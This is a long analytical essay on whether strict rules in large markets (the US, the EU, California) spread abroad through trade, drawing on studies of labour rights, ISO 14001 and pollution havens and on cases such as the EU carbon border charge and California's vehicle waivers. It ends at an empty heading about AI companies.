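The American double-hull law led to an international minimum standard that was about as strict, and in some respects stricter. The United States controlled access to a large part of the tanker trade and kept its law regardless of what the IMO decided. No other large economy had much to gain from single hulls, and double hulls added only a tiny cost per barrel. The law applied to ships that entered American waters, whereas the EU charged airlines for emissions over other countries and the open ocean. This made it easier for foreign governments to object to the EU's charge.

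A treaty is likely to set a weaker minimum standard when the leading jurisdiction can start a negotiation but cannot hold out. In 2012 the EU had a large market and a favourable court ruling, but it still suspended its rule when China and the United States resisted. That may have been the right decision if the alternative was a trade war and no scheme at all. But suspending a rule in return for talks rewards the other side for agreeing to something weak, and the suspension is awkward to reverse once a weak treaty exists.

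There may be no international minimum standard if a powerful country doesn't want one and can punish others for disagreeing. The shipping talks are not yet a clear example, because they could still produce a treaty. But the United States used access to its market to raise a shipping standard in 1990, and it used the same kind of threat in 2025 to try to stop one. This shows that its leverage in the double-hull case came from the size of its market and would have worked as well to block a standard.

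## Rules on how goods are made, and the evidence for a race to the bottom

Regulators in a strict market cannot enforce a production standard just by testing goods on arrival. A customs officer who opens a crate of shirts cannot see whether the people who sewed them were free to join a union, or whether the dye works cleaned its wastewater.

A manufacturer can also avoid a limit on smoke by building its next plant abroad and shipping the goods back. Suppose the limit adds €10 to the cost of each unit, freight from a foreign plant adds €6, and moving costs €20 million. The firm saves €4 a unit by leaving, so moving pays off if it expects to sell more than 5 million units. Makers of heavy, cheap goods such as cement tend to stay because freight costs too much. If makers of lighter goods leave, the strict country loses their factories and the world may have as much smoke as before.

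A firm that stays has little reason to follow the rule at its plants elsewhere, because it can run them under different rules and still make the same product.

Buyers can sometimes check factory conditions that a customs officer cannot. *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash, 2009) gives the example of Nike, which campaigners accused in the 1990s of tolerating abuse in its suppliers' factories. Nike first denied responsibility, then began to audit the suppliers and published a list of them. By 2008 the list had more than 700 factories in 47 countries, with about 700,000 workers, while Nike itself employed fewer than 25,000 people. But a factory that chooses and pays its own auditor, as in one scheme against child labour in the Indian carpet industry, has a reason to pick a lenient one.

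### A certificate for the factory

ISO 14001 is a voluntary standard for how a company manages its effects on the environment. It dates from 1996, and by the end of 2009 more than 220,000 sites in over 150 countries had a certificate. To get one, a company has to set environmental goals, assign responsibility for them and let an outside auditor check its procedures. Distant buyers can use the certificate to learn something about the factory that they can't learn from the goods.

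*Racing to the Bottom?* (Prakash and Potoski, 2006) followed 108 countries over seven years and found that firms were more likely to adopt ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, if firms in their country's main export markets had already done so. Car exhaust limits spread in much the same way, but no government had made ISO 14001 compulsory.

Researchers have since tested the link between exports and ISO 14001 many times, but journals may have preferred the studies that found one. Liston-Heyes and Heyes (2019), in *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001?*, combined 20 years of published results and found substantial publication bias. Some effect remained after they corrected for it, so exporting probably encourages firms to get the certificate, but less than the published studies suggest.

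It is less clear whether the certificate reduces pollution, because ISO 14001 prescribes procedures but does not limit emissions. A factory that pollutes heavily can qualify if it has goals and a system for pursuing them. Potoski and Prakash (2014), in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, found that the standard's effect on pollution depended on how strict a country's own regulation was. That may be why researchers disagree about whether the standard is effective.

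### Labour rights in law and in practice

Greenhill and colleagues used data on 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002 to look for a California effect on workers' rights to form unions, bargain collectively and strike.

They used scores covering 37 kinds of violation, based on reports from the US State Department, the International Labour Organization (ILO) and an international trade union federation. They separated violations written into law, such as a ban on unions, from violations in practice, such as the arrest of organisers. The score for laws ran from 0 to 28.5 and the score for practice from 0 to 27.5. Higher scores meant better protection.

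For each country, they then averaged the scores of its export destinations, weighted by how much it sold to each:

Average score of buyers = sum of (share of exports going to each buyer × that buyer's score)

A country that sends half its exports to a buyer scoring 28 and half to one scoring 20 has an average buyer score of 24. In 2002 the Democratic Republic of Congo scored 10.25 for its own laws, but its buyers averaged 27.4 because 68% of its exports went to Belgium. Thailand scored 21 and its buyers averaged 22. If trade spreads labour rights, Congo's laws should have been under more pressure to improve than Thailand's.

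The results supported this for laws. When the buyers' average was one point higher, the exporter's score was 0.20 points higher a year later, after allowing for its previous score, income, population, democracy, civil war, foreign investment and total trade. An estimated 64% of a country's score carries over from one year to the next, so a lasting one-point rise among the buyers would eventually add 0.20/(1 − 0.64), or about 0.56 points, to the exporter's score. Total trade made no significant difference.

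The effect on practice was weaker. It was too small to distinguish from zero after one or two years and reached 0.13 points after three, but that result disappeared when the calculation allowed for changes common to all countries in the same year. Foreign critics can read a new law but may not notice that it isn't enforced, so a government can satisfy them by passing the law and then save money by not enforcing it.

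Countries with good labour laws might prefer to buy from each other. To check this, Greenhill and colleagues replaced actual exports with exports predicted from distance, size, language and other things that labour rights could not have caused. The result for laws held up. It is less secure because most of the differences in the data are between countries rather than within one country over time. When they compared each country only with itself, they reported significant results after dropping income and population from the calculation.

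The formula also shows that exporters' laws come to resemble those of their buyers, which could make them better or worse. Greenhill and colleagues think the laws mostly improved, since governments rarely rewrite labour laws to weaken them. But a sizeable minority of the countries sold mainly to places with weaker protection than their own, and a government under pressure to cut costs can stop enforcing a law without repealing it.

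### When the largest buyer has weaker standards

As China bought more African metals and oil, Adolph, Quince and Prakash (2016) asked in *The Shanghai Effect* whether African countries' labour practices would move towards China's lower standards. They suggested this could happen even if China never pushed for it. China has no independent unions or free press to campaign about conditions at foreign suppliers, so African exporters who switch from European to Chinese buyers face less pressure from their customers to treat workers well.

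How much this matters depends on which buyers China replaces. Adolph and colleagues imagine a country that exports ten units: two to a buyer with a labour score of 10, two to China with a score of 15, two to a buyer scoring 24 and four to one scoring 27.5. The average score across the ten units is 20.8. The country then sells one more unit to China.

| Where the extra unit comes from | New average score of buyers |
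|---|---|
| New production | 20.3 |
| All other buyers, in proportion | 20.1 |
| The buyer with the lowest score | 21.3 |
| The buyer with the highest score | 19.6 |

Selling more to China raises the average standards of a country's export markets if those sales replace exports to a buyer with even lower standards. The amount a country exports to China therefore cannot show on its own whether trade is lowering standards.

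They applied this reasoning to 49 African countries. In data for 1986 to 2002, a one-point difference in the buyers' average score was associated with a 0.15-point difference in the exporter's score for labour practices a year later. They then estimated what would have happened in 43 countries if exports to China had already reached their 2009 level in the late 1990s. If those exports had replaced sales to the buyers with the highest standards, nine countries would have lost half a point or more on the 27.5-point scale. The estimated effect across the continent was small. The largest declines were in countries such as Mauritania and Zambia, which sent about 45% of their exports to China and sold mostly metals.

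These figures are projections, because the detailed scores stop in 2002, before most of the growth in trade with China. They also assume that Chinese buyers influence exporters as other buyers do. When Adolph and colleagues tried to estimate China's influence separately, the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from other buyers' influence or from zero. A coarser measure that runs to 2010 identified nearly the same countries, though with weaker statistical support. The study makes it plausible that trade can transmit weak standards as well as strict ones, but gives little reason to expect a collapse in standards.

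### Competitors that copy each other's pollution

Countries face pressure from competitors as well as customers. The race to the bottom is mainly a theory about competitors, and total trade is a poor measure of competition. For example, weak rules in a country that exports microchips put little pressure on a country that exports coffee.

Cao and Prakash (2010), in *Trade Competition and Domestic Pollution*, measured competition between countries by the overlap in the products they sold to the same destinations. They followed 140 countries from 1980 to 2003 and asked whether a country's pollution intensity changed with that of its closest competitors. They measured water pollution by biochemical oxygen demand, which is how much oxygen organic waste removes from the water, and air pollution by sulphur dioxide.

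On water pollution, countries followed their competitors whether those competitors became stricter or laxer, but on air pollution they responded only when competitors became laxer. This is better evidence for a race to the bottom than most, because it concerns the rivals a government would worry about. But pollution intensity is an imperfect measure of regulation, since a new type of furnace or a change in what a country makes can alter its emissions without any decision by its government.

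A later article by Cao and Prakash, *Trade Competition and Environmental Regulations* (2012), examined written rules and enforcement separately in the same countries and years. Governments under trade pressure did not rewrite their environmental laws, but they relaxed standards in practice where few other political bodies could block them. Bodies with that power restrained governments more on air pollution than on water pollution, which Cao and Prakash attribute to dirty air being more visible to city voters.

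This complements the finding on labour rights. Pressure from strict buyers improves laws more than practice, while pressure from lax competitors does more harm to practice than to laws. Comparing only the statutes would therefore overstate trading up and understate the race to the bottom.

### Whether dirty industries move

If strict rules drive factories abroad, the move should appear in trade statistics. Economists distinguish the pollution haven effect, in which a stricter rule shifts some production to places with laxer rules, from the pollution haven hypothesis. The hypothesis is the stronger claim that freer trade moves dirty industry to those places on a large scale. The effect can exist even if the hypothesis is false, because wages, skills, fuel and distance to customers also influence where firms build.

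Levinson and Taylor, in *Unmasking the pollution haven effect*, found the effect in American trade with Canada and Mexico. Among 130 manufacturing industries between 1977 and 1986, those whose pollution control costs rose most also had the largest increases in net imports. For the average industry, the increase in net imports due to regulation equaled about 10% of the growth in trade. That is large enough to worry an affected industry, but other causes mattered far more to trade overall.

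Later reviews agree that the effect is real but usually modest. In 2017 the economists Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded that strict environmental rules could cause small losses of trade, jobs and factories in the short run, mostly in industries that use a lot of energy or pollute heavily. *Globalization and the Environment*, a 2022 review by Brian Copeland, Joseph Shapiro and Scott Taylor, reported that manufacturing in rich countries had become cleaner mainly because industries emitted less per unit they made. Moving the dirtiest industries abroad contributed much less.

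Opening to trade need not make production dirtier in a poorer country either. China's manufacturing output grew rapidly from 1998 to 2012, while its sulphur dioxide emissions grew much more slowly. *China's Manufacturing Pollution, Environmental Regulation and Trade* (Xie, 2024) links lower pollution per unit of output both to China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO) and to the government's five-year plan for 2006 to 2010. Total emissions can still rise if output grows faster than pollution per unit falls.

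### Falling standards and standards that fail to rise

Trade figures cannot show regulatory chill, because no factory moves when a government drops a proposed limit on smoke for fear of losing a steelworks. Comparing a country's rules with its own earlier ones can miss it too. Suppose a country's score for environmental protection rises from 10 to 12 over a decade, but would have risen to 15 in a closed economy as voters grew richer. The comparison shows a rise of 2 points, even though competition kept the score 3 points lower than it would have been.

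The air pollution result in Cao and Prakash's 2010 study shows how this could happen. If countries follow competitors that loosen their standards but ignore those that tighten them, a government that tightens its standards alone bears the cost and gets no followers. Every government may then wait, and standards would stay where they are.

In the labour study, average labour scores fell slightly between 1985 and 2002, in rich countries as well as developing ones, but exporters with stricter buyers tended to have better laws. Greenhill and colleagues infer that trade with strict countries slowed the decline, so the falling average does not prove that trade lowered standards.

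### Import rules that reach the factory

A government can make market access depend on how goods are produced, but for years many trade lawyers doubted that world trade rules allowed it. The shrimp–turtle case settled part of the question. Sea turtles drown in shrimp nets, and American boats had to fit a device that lets the turtles escape. A 1989 US law also banned shrimp imports from countries whose fleets did not give turtles comparable protection, although the shrimp itself looks the same whether or not turtles are protected. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the WTO.

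In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that an exception for conserving exhaustible natural resources could cover such a ban, but it ruled against the United States for applying the ban unfairly. American officials had demanded essentially the same programme from every country, whatever the local conditions. They had given some Caribbean and Latin American countries three years to adapt and the Asian countries four months, and had negotiated seriously with some governments but not others. The United States then agreed to accept other methods that worked equally well. It kept the ban, and in 2001 it won when Malaysia complained again.

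After this case, a government may apply production standards to imports for certain purposes if it treats countries even-handedly and lets them reach the goal in their own way. Adolph and colleagues therefore overstate the limits when they write that WTO rules prevent governments from applying such standards. Labour rights are harder to fit within the exceptions, which mention prison labour but not the right to join a union.

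Governments can also reward compliance with extra market access. From 1999 to 2004, the United States let Cambodia sell it more clothing if Cambodia enforced its own labour law, and ILO monitors inspected the factories. Textiles and clothing brought in 80% of Cambodia's export earnings, so the offer was valuable. Compliance was incomplete, but studies that Greenhill and colleagues cite found that workers' rights were widely respected, and some American buyers increased their orders.

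The monitors may have made the difference. More broadly, developing countries in trade agreements with enforceable human rights conditions had better labour laws but no better labour practices, and few of those agreements put inspectors in factories. Still, Cambodia was a small country that depended heavily on one industry and one customer, and a larger exporter could have refused the offer more easily.

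### The EU's carbon border charge

Factories in the EU need permits for the carbon dioxide they emit, which gives them a reason to move abroad and export back to the EU. Under the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have owed a matching charge since January 2026 on the emissions from producing these goods.

The EU makes importers responsible for proving what foreign factories emit. Importers without verified figures have to use default values, to which the EU adds a mark-up, so a low-emission producer gains by disclosing its emissions. For most of these goods, companies that import no more than 50 tonnes a year are exempt. This spares about 90% of importers but leaves about 99% of the emissions covered.

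Take a tonne of steel whose production released 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the EU price is €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide and the producer has already paid €20 per tonne at home, the charge is

2 × (€80 − €20) = €120

This is the charge before the phase-in adjustment. European factories still receive many of their permits free, up to a benchmark based on efficient plants, and the EU reduces the border charge to match. The number of free permits falls each year until 2034. If the foreign producer emits exactly the benchmark amount, and the EU scales the credit for the producer's home carbon price in the same way, the importer owes the following amounts.

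| Year of import | Share of the full charge | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.5% | €3.00 |
| 2028 | 10% | €12.00 |
| 2030 | 48.5% | €58.20 |
| 2034 | 100% | €120.00 |

A dirtier producer pays more from the start, because the discount covers only emissions up to the benchmark. If the benchmark for this steel were 1.5 tonnes, the importer would owe the 2026 charge on 2 − (0.975 × 1.5), or about 0.54 tonnes. At €80 a tonne, that is €43 before any credit for carbon costs at home.

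The actual price has been close to the one in the example. The European Commission put it at about €75 for imports in the first quarter of 2026, which would make the full charge €110 instead of €120. Importers start buying certificates for goods imported in 2026 in February 2027.

The credit for carbon costs already paid gives the exporting country's government a reason to set its own carbon price. In the example with the full charge, the steelmaker pays €160 on the tonne of steel, of which that government collects €40 and the EU collects €120. If the government raises its carbon price to €80, the steelmaker still pays €160, but the government collects all of it.

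This works neatly only for steel that goes to the EU. A carbon price normally also covers steel sold at home and in other countries, on which producers owed no European charge. If one tonne in ten goes to the EU, then for every ten tonnes the higher price collects €120 that would have gone to the EU and takes another €1,080 from producers on the other nine. The government could return that money in other ways, but steelmakers would probably still oppose the higher price. A country that sells much of its steel to the EU has a far stronger reason to raise its carbon price.

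Exporters can also split their production. A company with one clean plant and one dirty plant can send the clean steel to Europe and the rest elsewhere, as American ranchers reserved hormone-free cattle for European buyers. The importer then pays less, even though total emissions have not changed.

### Carbon prices that followed

Several governments have introduced or widened carbon pricing since the Commission proposed the charge in July 2021. Turkey, which sends roughly 40% of its exports to the EU, passed a climate law in July 2025 that provides for a carbon market, and officials have presented it as a response to the charge. Serbia introduced a carbon tax in 2026 at about €4 a tonne. A tax that low keeps a little revenue in Serbia but gives factories hardly any reason to cut emissions.

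China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in March 2025, and all three are subject to the European charge. The Chinese government had listed these industries for inclusion in 2016, five years before the Commission proposed the charge, so the extension may not have been a response to it, despite the timing. India adopted the rules for its carbon trading scheme in 2023 while strongly opposing the charge. Brazil passed a carbon market law in December 2024. Both countries also had their own climate commitments to meet.

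The evidence is strongest for Turkey and Serbia, which depend on the European market and whose officials tied their plans to the charge. But Turkey had been preparing for a carbon market with World Bank help since 2013, so the charge may have sped up an existing plan. For China, India and Brazil, it was probably one reason among several. Measuring its influence properly would require comparing countries that were otherwise equally likely to price carbon but sold different amounts of steel or cement to the EU. The level of the new prices would also matter, since a very low carbon price, like an unenforced labour law, changes little in practice.

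Russia also began a WTO case against the charge in May 2025. The shrimp–turtle ruling helps the EU, because the charge gives credit for carbon prices paid abroad and applies to each producer's own emissions. But the charge gives credit only for carbon prices. A factory that spent as much to obey a strict foreign emissions limit gets no credit for that expense, although its goods face a lower charge if its emissions are lower.

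### Forests and the Icarus effect

The EU's deforestation regulation covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soya and wood, and many products made from them. It bans their sale in the EU unless the producer obeyed local law and nobody cleared forest after 31 December 2020 to produce them. Companies must give the coordinates of the plots where the goods were produced, and authorities can compare these with satellite images. A plot of land, unlike a factory, cannot move, and the images show whether it still has trees.

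Tracing a bag of coffee to the plot where it was grown is difficult because beans from thousands of small farms may pass through several traders, who mix them before export. The law bars companies from mixing compliant goods with goods of unknown origin, so traders have to map the farms and keep the beans apart. Once they can do that, they can also send the compliant beans to Europe and the others elsewhere. More than two thirds of Brazil's soya exports go to China, so producers can still sell plenty of soya from newly cleared land outside Europe.

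The regulation was due to apply to larger companies from 30 December 2024. Producer countries and European industries objected, and the EU postponed it for a year shortly before that date. In December 2025 the EU postponed it again, to 30 December 2026 for large and medium-sized companies and 30 June 2027 for most small ones, partly because officials feared that the computer system for company declarations would fail under the load. The EU also reduced the paperwork for firms further down the supply chain and for small producers in low-risk countries.

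Some large food companies, including Nestlé and Ferrero, had opposed a further delay. They had already paid to trace their supplies, and a delay helped competitors that had not. Exporters that had adapted to American exhaust limits had the same kind of interest in a strict rule at home. Each postponement weakens that interest, because companies learn that waiting can be cheaper than preparing.

The regulation may also cause the Icarus effect that Purnhagen and Wesseler (2026) describe, because compliance could cost some producers more than access to Europe is worth. For example, a coffee farmer who sells 500 kilograms a year and earns €0.20 more per kilogram from European buyers would gain €100 a year from access to Europe. If mapping her land and keeping records cost €150 a year, she would sell elsewhere. An estate that sells 500 tonnes at the same premium would gain €100,000 and could easily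 afford the same paperwork. The rule could therefore drive small farmers who have cleared no forest out of the European market, while larger producers stay.

It is too early to say whether this will happen on a large scale, since the law's demands changed twice before it took effect. Cooperatives can spread the cost of mapping among their members, and buyers may pay for it if they need the coffee. But farmers who do leave will sell to less strict buyers. Adolph and colleagues warn that when a European tariff redirects a country's exports to China, the exporter's average customer likewise becomes less strict, even though Europe's rules have not changed.

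## What happens when the leading jurisdiction loosens or is overruled

The EU postponed its deforestation law before anyone had to obey it. A leading jurisdiction can also repeal a rule that firms have followed for years, or a higher authority can override the rule. Whether standards elsewhere then fall depends on what was keeping them high.

### What a firm does after a repeal

The earlier calculation compared selling one version with selling two. After a repeal, the firm has another option, which is to go back to the old version everywhere. It then never pays F, the fixed cost of a second version. Suppose that going back costs S, for things like retooling and new approvals, and that the firm expects to sell q more units in all its markets. It goes back if

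(d − v)q > S

The firm cannot recover K, the one-time cost of complying, so K no longer affects its decision. Past spending therefore protects a standard only if it makes going back expensive or has made the strict version cheaper to produce. Customers may also have come to prefer the strict version, which raises v. If v reaches d, the firm gains nothing by going back.

Another strict market gives better protection. The firm still has to make the strict version for that market, so selling the old version elsewhere costs F as well as S. Suppose a firm loses $25 on each strict unit and expects to sell 5 million more. Going back to the old version would cost $50 million (S), and selling two versions would add $80 million (F). If every market becomes lax, going back saves $125 million and costs $50 million, so the firm does it. If a market of 1 million units stays strict, going back in the other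 markets would save $100 million on 4 million units but cost $130 million, so the firm keeps selling the strict version everywhere.

A high F therefore helps a strict rule spread but does not keep standards high once no strict market remains. A high F then favours a single lax version for everyone.

Countries that copied a rule can remain strict markets after the original is repealed, as long as their laws do not depend on it. Exhaust limits have a good record of lasting, since Saikawa found that no country had repealed them by 2009. But a repeal also removes the model for governments that have not yet acted, and their exporters lose a reason to ask for the rule.

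### California's waiver and the states that copy it

The Clean Air Act generally stops American states from setting their own emission limits for new vehicles. When federal law displaces state rules in this way, it is called preemption. California had begun controlling car pollution before the federal government did, so in 1967 Congress let it apply for a waiver. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) now decides these applications.

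California must first determine that its standards are, taken together, at least as protective as the federal ones. The EPA can refuse a waiver only if that determination is arbitrary, if the state does not need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or if they conflict with a section of the act that deals largely with whether manufacturers have the time and technology to comply. The agency has granted more than 100 waivers and refused only one in full, according to the September 2026 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*.

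Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards without a waiver of their own. Their rules must be identical to California's, and manufacturers must get two years' notice. Mondaq's *Clearing The Air* describes the result as a choice between building "federal cars" and "California cars". By May 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of the standards. California's regulator estimated that the states following the standards accounted for 39.7% of new registrations of cars and other light vehicles, and 25.4% of heavy vehicles. California alone accounts for about 11% of new light-vehicle registrations.

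States that copy California's rule shrink the market for cars built to the laxer federal rule, which gives carmakers less reason to build a separate version for it. For example, a carmaker might sell a million cars a year in the United States, lose $100 on each car it builds to California's rule instead of the federal one, and have to pay $75 million a year to make a separate federal version. If only California had the strict rule, the carmaker would save $89 million on the other 890,000 cars, so it would build both versions. With 39.7% of the market under the strict rule, it would save only about $60 million, so it would build all its cars to California's rule. Grist's *Under Trump, California's clean car rules are essential — and vulnerable* reports that many companies have built California cars for the whole country, though the warning to California car buyers that Frankenreiter cited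 shows that not all did.

Other states may copy only those California standards that have a waiver. If California loses its waiver, their rules lose their legal basis too, so 17 copies give much less protection than 17 independent laws would.

### How Congress overruled California

The first Trump administration withdrew part of California's 2013 emissions waiver in September 2019. Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen then made agreements with California to keep reducing emissions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, repeating an appeals court's explanation, said the automakers had done so because they had already invested in cleaner fleets and demand for electric cars was growing. The Biden administration restored the waiver in 2022.

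In this case the standard largely survived, at least at those five companies. But they had good reason to expect a new president to bring the rule back, and carmakers that plan their models years ahead may not redesign them for a repeal they expect to be short.

In 2025 the second Trump administration used a method that is harder to reverse. The EPA sent Congress three California waivers under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel a new federal rule with a simple majority in the Senate, instead of the 60 votes that most legislation needs. After Congress cancels a rule, the agency may not issue substantially the same one again unless a new law allows it. The waivers covered the state's plan to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035, its rising quotas for zero-emission trucks, and its limits on nitrogen oxides from heavy vehicles.

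The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress on the act, and the Senate's parliamentarian concluded that the act did not apply because waivers were not rules. The Senate adopted a procedural ruling to get around that advice and approved the three resolutions by slim majorities. President Trump signed them on 12 June 2025.

California and ten other states sued the same day. At a hearing in February 2026, Judge Haywood Gilliam saw "some irregularity" in how Congress had acted, according to California Insider's *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress*. But he said some of the states' claims faced "a significant challenge", Law360's *State of California et al v. United States of America et al* reported. The case was still pending in November 2026.

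In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, the oldest from 2009, and in July it sent another two. On 2 September Judge Beryl Howell ordered the agency to restore the four sent in June to their former status, pointing out that the waivers stated they were not rules. The administration appealed, with support from oil and gas groups and senior Republican senators. By then the Senate had effectively run out of time to vote on repeal, according to *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* (Shepardson, 2026).

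At the end of 2026, California can still enforce its older car standards, but it cannot enforce the newer ones unless the courts restore them. The older standards do not require further emissions cuts, though they may stop carmakers from undoing earlier ones. They now matter more because Congress has abolished the penalties for missing federal fuel-economy standards and the administration has loosened those standards. Grist calls California's remaining rules the country's most important government policy on vehicle emissions.

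Even these could fall in a separate lawsuit, in which the administration argues that limits on greenhouse gases from cars amount to fuel-economy rules, which states may not set. Federal judges have rejected that argument before, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on it.

### Which companies and states kept to the rules

Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers lobbied Congress for relief from California's rules in 2025. The industry's main association later applied to defend the resolutions in court, while a group of companies that promote electric vehicles applied to join the case on the states' side, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. United States*. In July 2026 an appeals court allowed three groups of carmakers and dealers to join the case, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*.

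Carmakers responded much less favourably to California than in 2019, probably because the newer rules were so much stricter. They required 35% of new cars to be zero-emission or plug-in hybrid in model year 2026 and 100% in 2035. Most carmakers were far from meeting those targets in 2025 and had yet to spend much of the money they would need to do so. Past investment can help keep a standard in place, but it gives a company little reason to support a stricter one.

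Some carmakers have since cut back on electric vehicles. In December 2025 Ford announced $19.5 billion in charges as it dropped several electric models. The loss of California's waiver is only one possible reason, since a federal tax credit of up to $7,500 for buyers had ended in September and demand was weak. According to Grist, most carmakers have not said whether they would try to meet the cancelled rules if a court restored them.

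General Motors' president, Mark Reuss, said his company was slower on electric vehicles but had invested in them because "the whole world is moving that way". Other strict markets still give GM a reason to make electric cars, but some of them are loosening their rules too. In September 2025, Canada suspended its electric car quota for 2026. Three months later, the European Commission proposed replacing the EU's 100% cut in new cars' carbon dioxide emissions from 2035 with a 90% cut.

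Truck makers went further than carmakers. In 2023 the largest ones promised to meet California's standards whatever the courts decided about the state's authority, in return for more time and flexibility. The pact broke down within weeks of a legal defeat for the state, when Daimler Truck and other manufacturers sued in August 2025 to escape its rules. That October, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California granted part of the injunction they wanted in *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. CA Air Resources Board* (2025). A year later the federal government was still asking a court to stop California from enforcing its standards against them, according to Chiem's *Feds Say Calif. 'Clean Trucks' Pact Usurps Emissions Rules* (2026).

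The states that had copied California's rules also responded differently. Ten of them, including New York, New Jersey and Washington, joined California's lawsuit. But Virginia had stopped following California at the end of 2024, and Maryland and Vermont delayed enforcement of the electric car quotas in spring 2025. All three acted before Trump signed the resolutions, so they were responding to the difficulty of the rules themselves. Vermont still joined the lawsuit, presumably to keep the option of enforcing the quotas later.

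Two courts have considered how carmakers would respond if California lost its power. In 2024 a federal appeals court dismissed fuel producers' challenge to the restored waiver because they had not shown that carmakers would sell more petrol cars without it. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2025. It thought carmakers would probably sell more petrol cars, and asked why California would defend rules that made no difference. The justices had to decide only whether the fuel producers could sue, so they did not estimate how large the change would be.

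### The EU's due diligence directive

A higher authority overruled California's newer rules, whereas the EU narrowed its own Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive. The 2024 directive required large companies to look for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their own operations and those of their suppliers, and to act on what they found. It also applied to foreign companies with enough sales in the EU. The EU delayed the directive in April 2025 and adopted a much narrower version in February 2026.

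| | 2024 directive | After the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450m turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5bn turnover |
| Foreign companies covered | Over €450m turnover in the EU | Over €1.5bn turnover in the EU |
| Plan for cutting climate emissions | Required | Not required |
| EU-wide rule on civil liability | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
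| First companies must comply | July 2027 | July 2029 |

Foreign governments and companies had pressed for changes like these. In December 2024 Qatar's energy minister threatened to stop selling gas to the EU if the directive led to large fines. The threat was credible because the fines were based on worldwide turnover. For a company that makes a tenth of its sales in Europe, a 5% fine would equal half its European revenue. In an August 2025 trade statement with the United States, the EU promised to try to keep the directive from unduly restricting transatlantic trade. Two months later, the American and Qatari energy ministers jointly warned European leaders that the law endangered gas supplies.

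Some firms had signalled that they might reduce or pause their EU operations, according to *Brussels power, not Brussels overreach* by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank. The institute objected that a foreign group with only a "modest subsidiary" in the EU could face duties across its worldwide operations. That somewhat overstates the problem, since €450 million is a lot of turnover, but the duties did extend far beyond the EU.

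Still, much of the pressure came from inside the EU. The European Commission proposed the first cuts in February 2025, six months before the trade statement, as part of a drive to make European companies more competitive. In May both the German chancellor and the French president called for the EU to abandon the directive. The Commission had wanted companies to keep writing climate plans without having to carry them out, but the final law dropped the requirement to write them, as the United States and Qatar wanted. The United States did not get the exemption it sought for American companies. Foreign pressure probably enlarged cuts that the EU had already begun.

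The original directive was easy for the EU to cut back because no company had yet had to comply with it. France's own 2017 due diligence law remains in force. The EU also cut back climate reporting rules, but California is another market with strict ones. In November 2026 an appeals court let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but blocked a requirement to report those of suppliers and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California’s Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements*.

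### Whether the great powers have to agree

In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that effective global standards depend on agreement among the great economic powers, meaning governments whose markets are so large that other countries need access to them more than the reverse. When he wrote, these were the United States and the EU. Each wants international rules close to its domestic ones, so that its own firms and voters have less to change. If the great powers agree, they can reward other countries with access to their markets and threaten to withhold it. If they disagree, each tries to recruit other countries to its own standard.

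Drezner predicts four outcomes, depending also on whether smaller countries share the great powers' interests.

| | Smaller countries' interests are close to the great powers' | Smaller countries' interests are far from the great powers' |
|---|---|---|
| Great powers agree | Harmonised standards | Club standards |
| Great powers disagree | Rival standards | Sham standards |

Club standards are rules that the great powers write in a small group and press on everyone else, as they did with rules against money laundering. Sham standards exist on paper, but no one enforces them. Drezner's main example of rival standards is genetically modified food, which the EU restricted and the United States did not.

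The due diligence directive fits his account fairly well. The EU tried to apply its rule to American companies without the US government's agreement, and then had to promise that government changes to the rule. But no rival standard appeared, because the United States wanted less regulation and offered no due diligence law of its own. The EU also kept a weaker rule that still covers the largest foreign companies.

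California is a harder case for Drezner. It is not a great power in his sense, yet for decades it raised car standards well beyond its borders while the federal government preferred looser ones. It was stopped in 2025 because it is subject to federal law, which has nothing to do with the size of its market. Drezner's account fits what has happened since better. The United States now wants much looser rules on cars' greenhouse gases than the EU or China does, and carmakers may come to make mainly electric cars for some countries and petrol cars and hybrids for others.

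In answer to Drezner, Bradford's theory holds that firms may follow the stricter version of a rule even when governments disagree about it. On this view, a loose American rule does not compete with a strict European one, since a company can obey both at once. In Drezner's own field, for example, Monsanto withdrew its genetically modified wheat after farmers feared for their exports.

The opinion piece in Competition Policy International adds that the biggest importers set the rules for cross-border trade, whatever the size of their economies. The EU buys about 30% of the world's imported services, and Meta and Apple each earn more than a fifth of their revenue in Europe. When Britain introduced its own product safety mark after leaving the EU, many firms did not want a separate assessment for a smaller market, so Britain kept accepting the EU's mark for most products. This shows how hard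 it is to establish a rival standard, but Drezner would have expected the same result, because Britain is too small to be a great power in his sense.

Bradford's answer works as long as the strict jurisdiction keeps its rule. Even when governments disagree, a company cannot complete a merger in one jurisdiction but not the other, and it may not bother to make a different phone for each market. But the same opinion piece warned in January 2025 that a second Trump administration might retaliate against EU rules it considered unfair, and market size alone does not protect the EU from retaliation. Europe's need for imported gas gave Qatar and the United States leverage over the due diligence directive that they would not have had over a rule on charging ports.

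## Whether AI companies build one model for the strictest market

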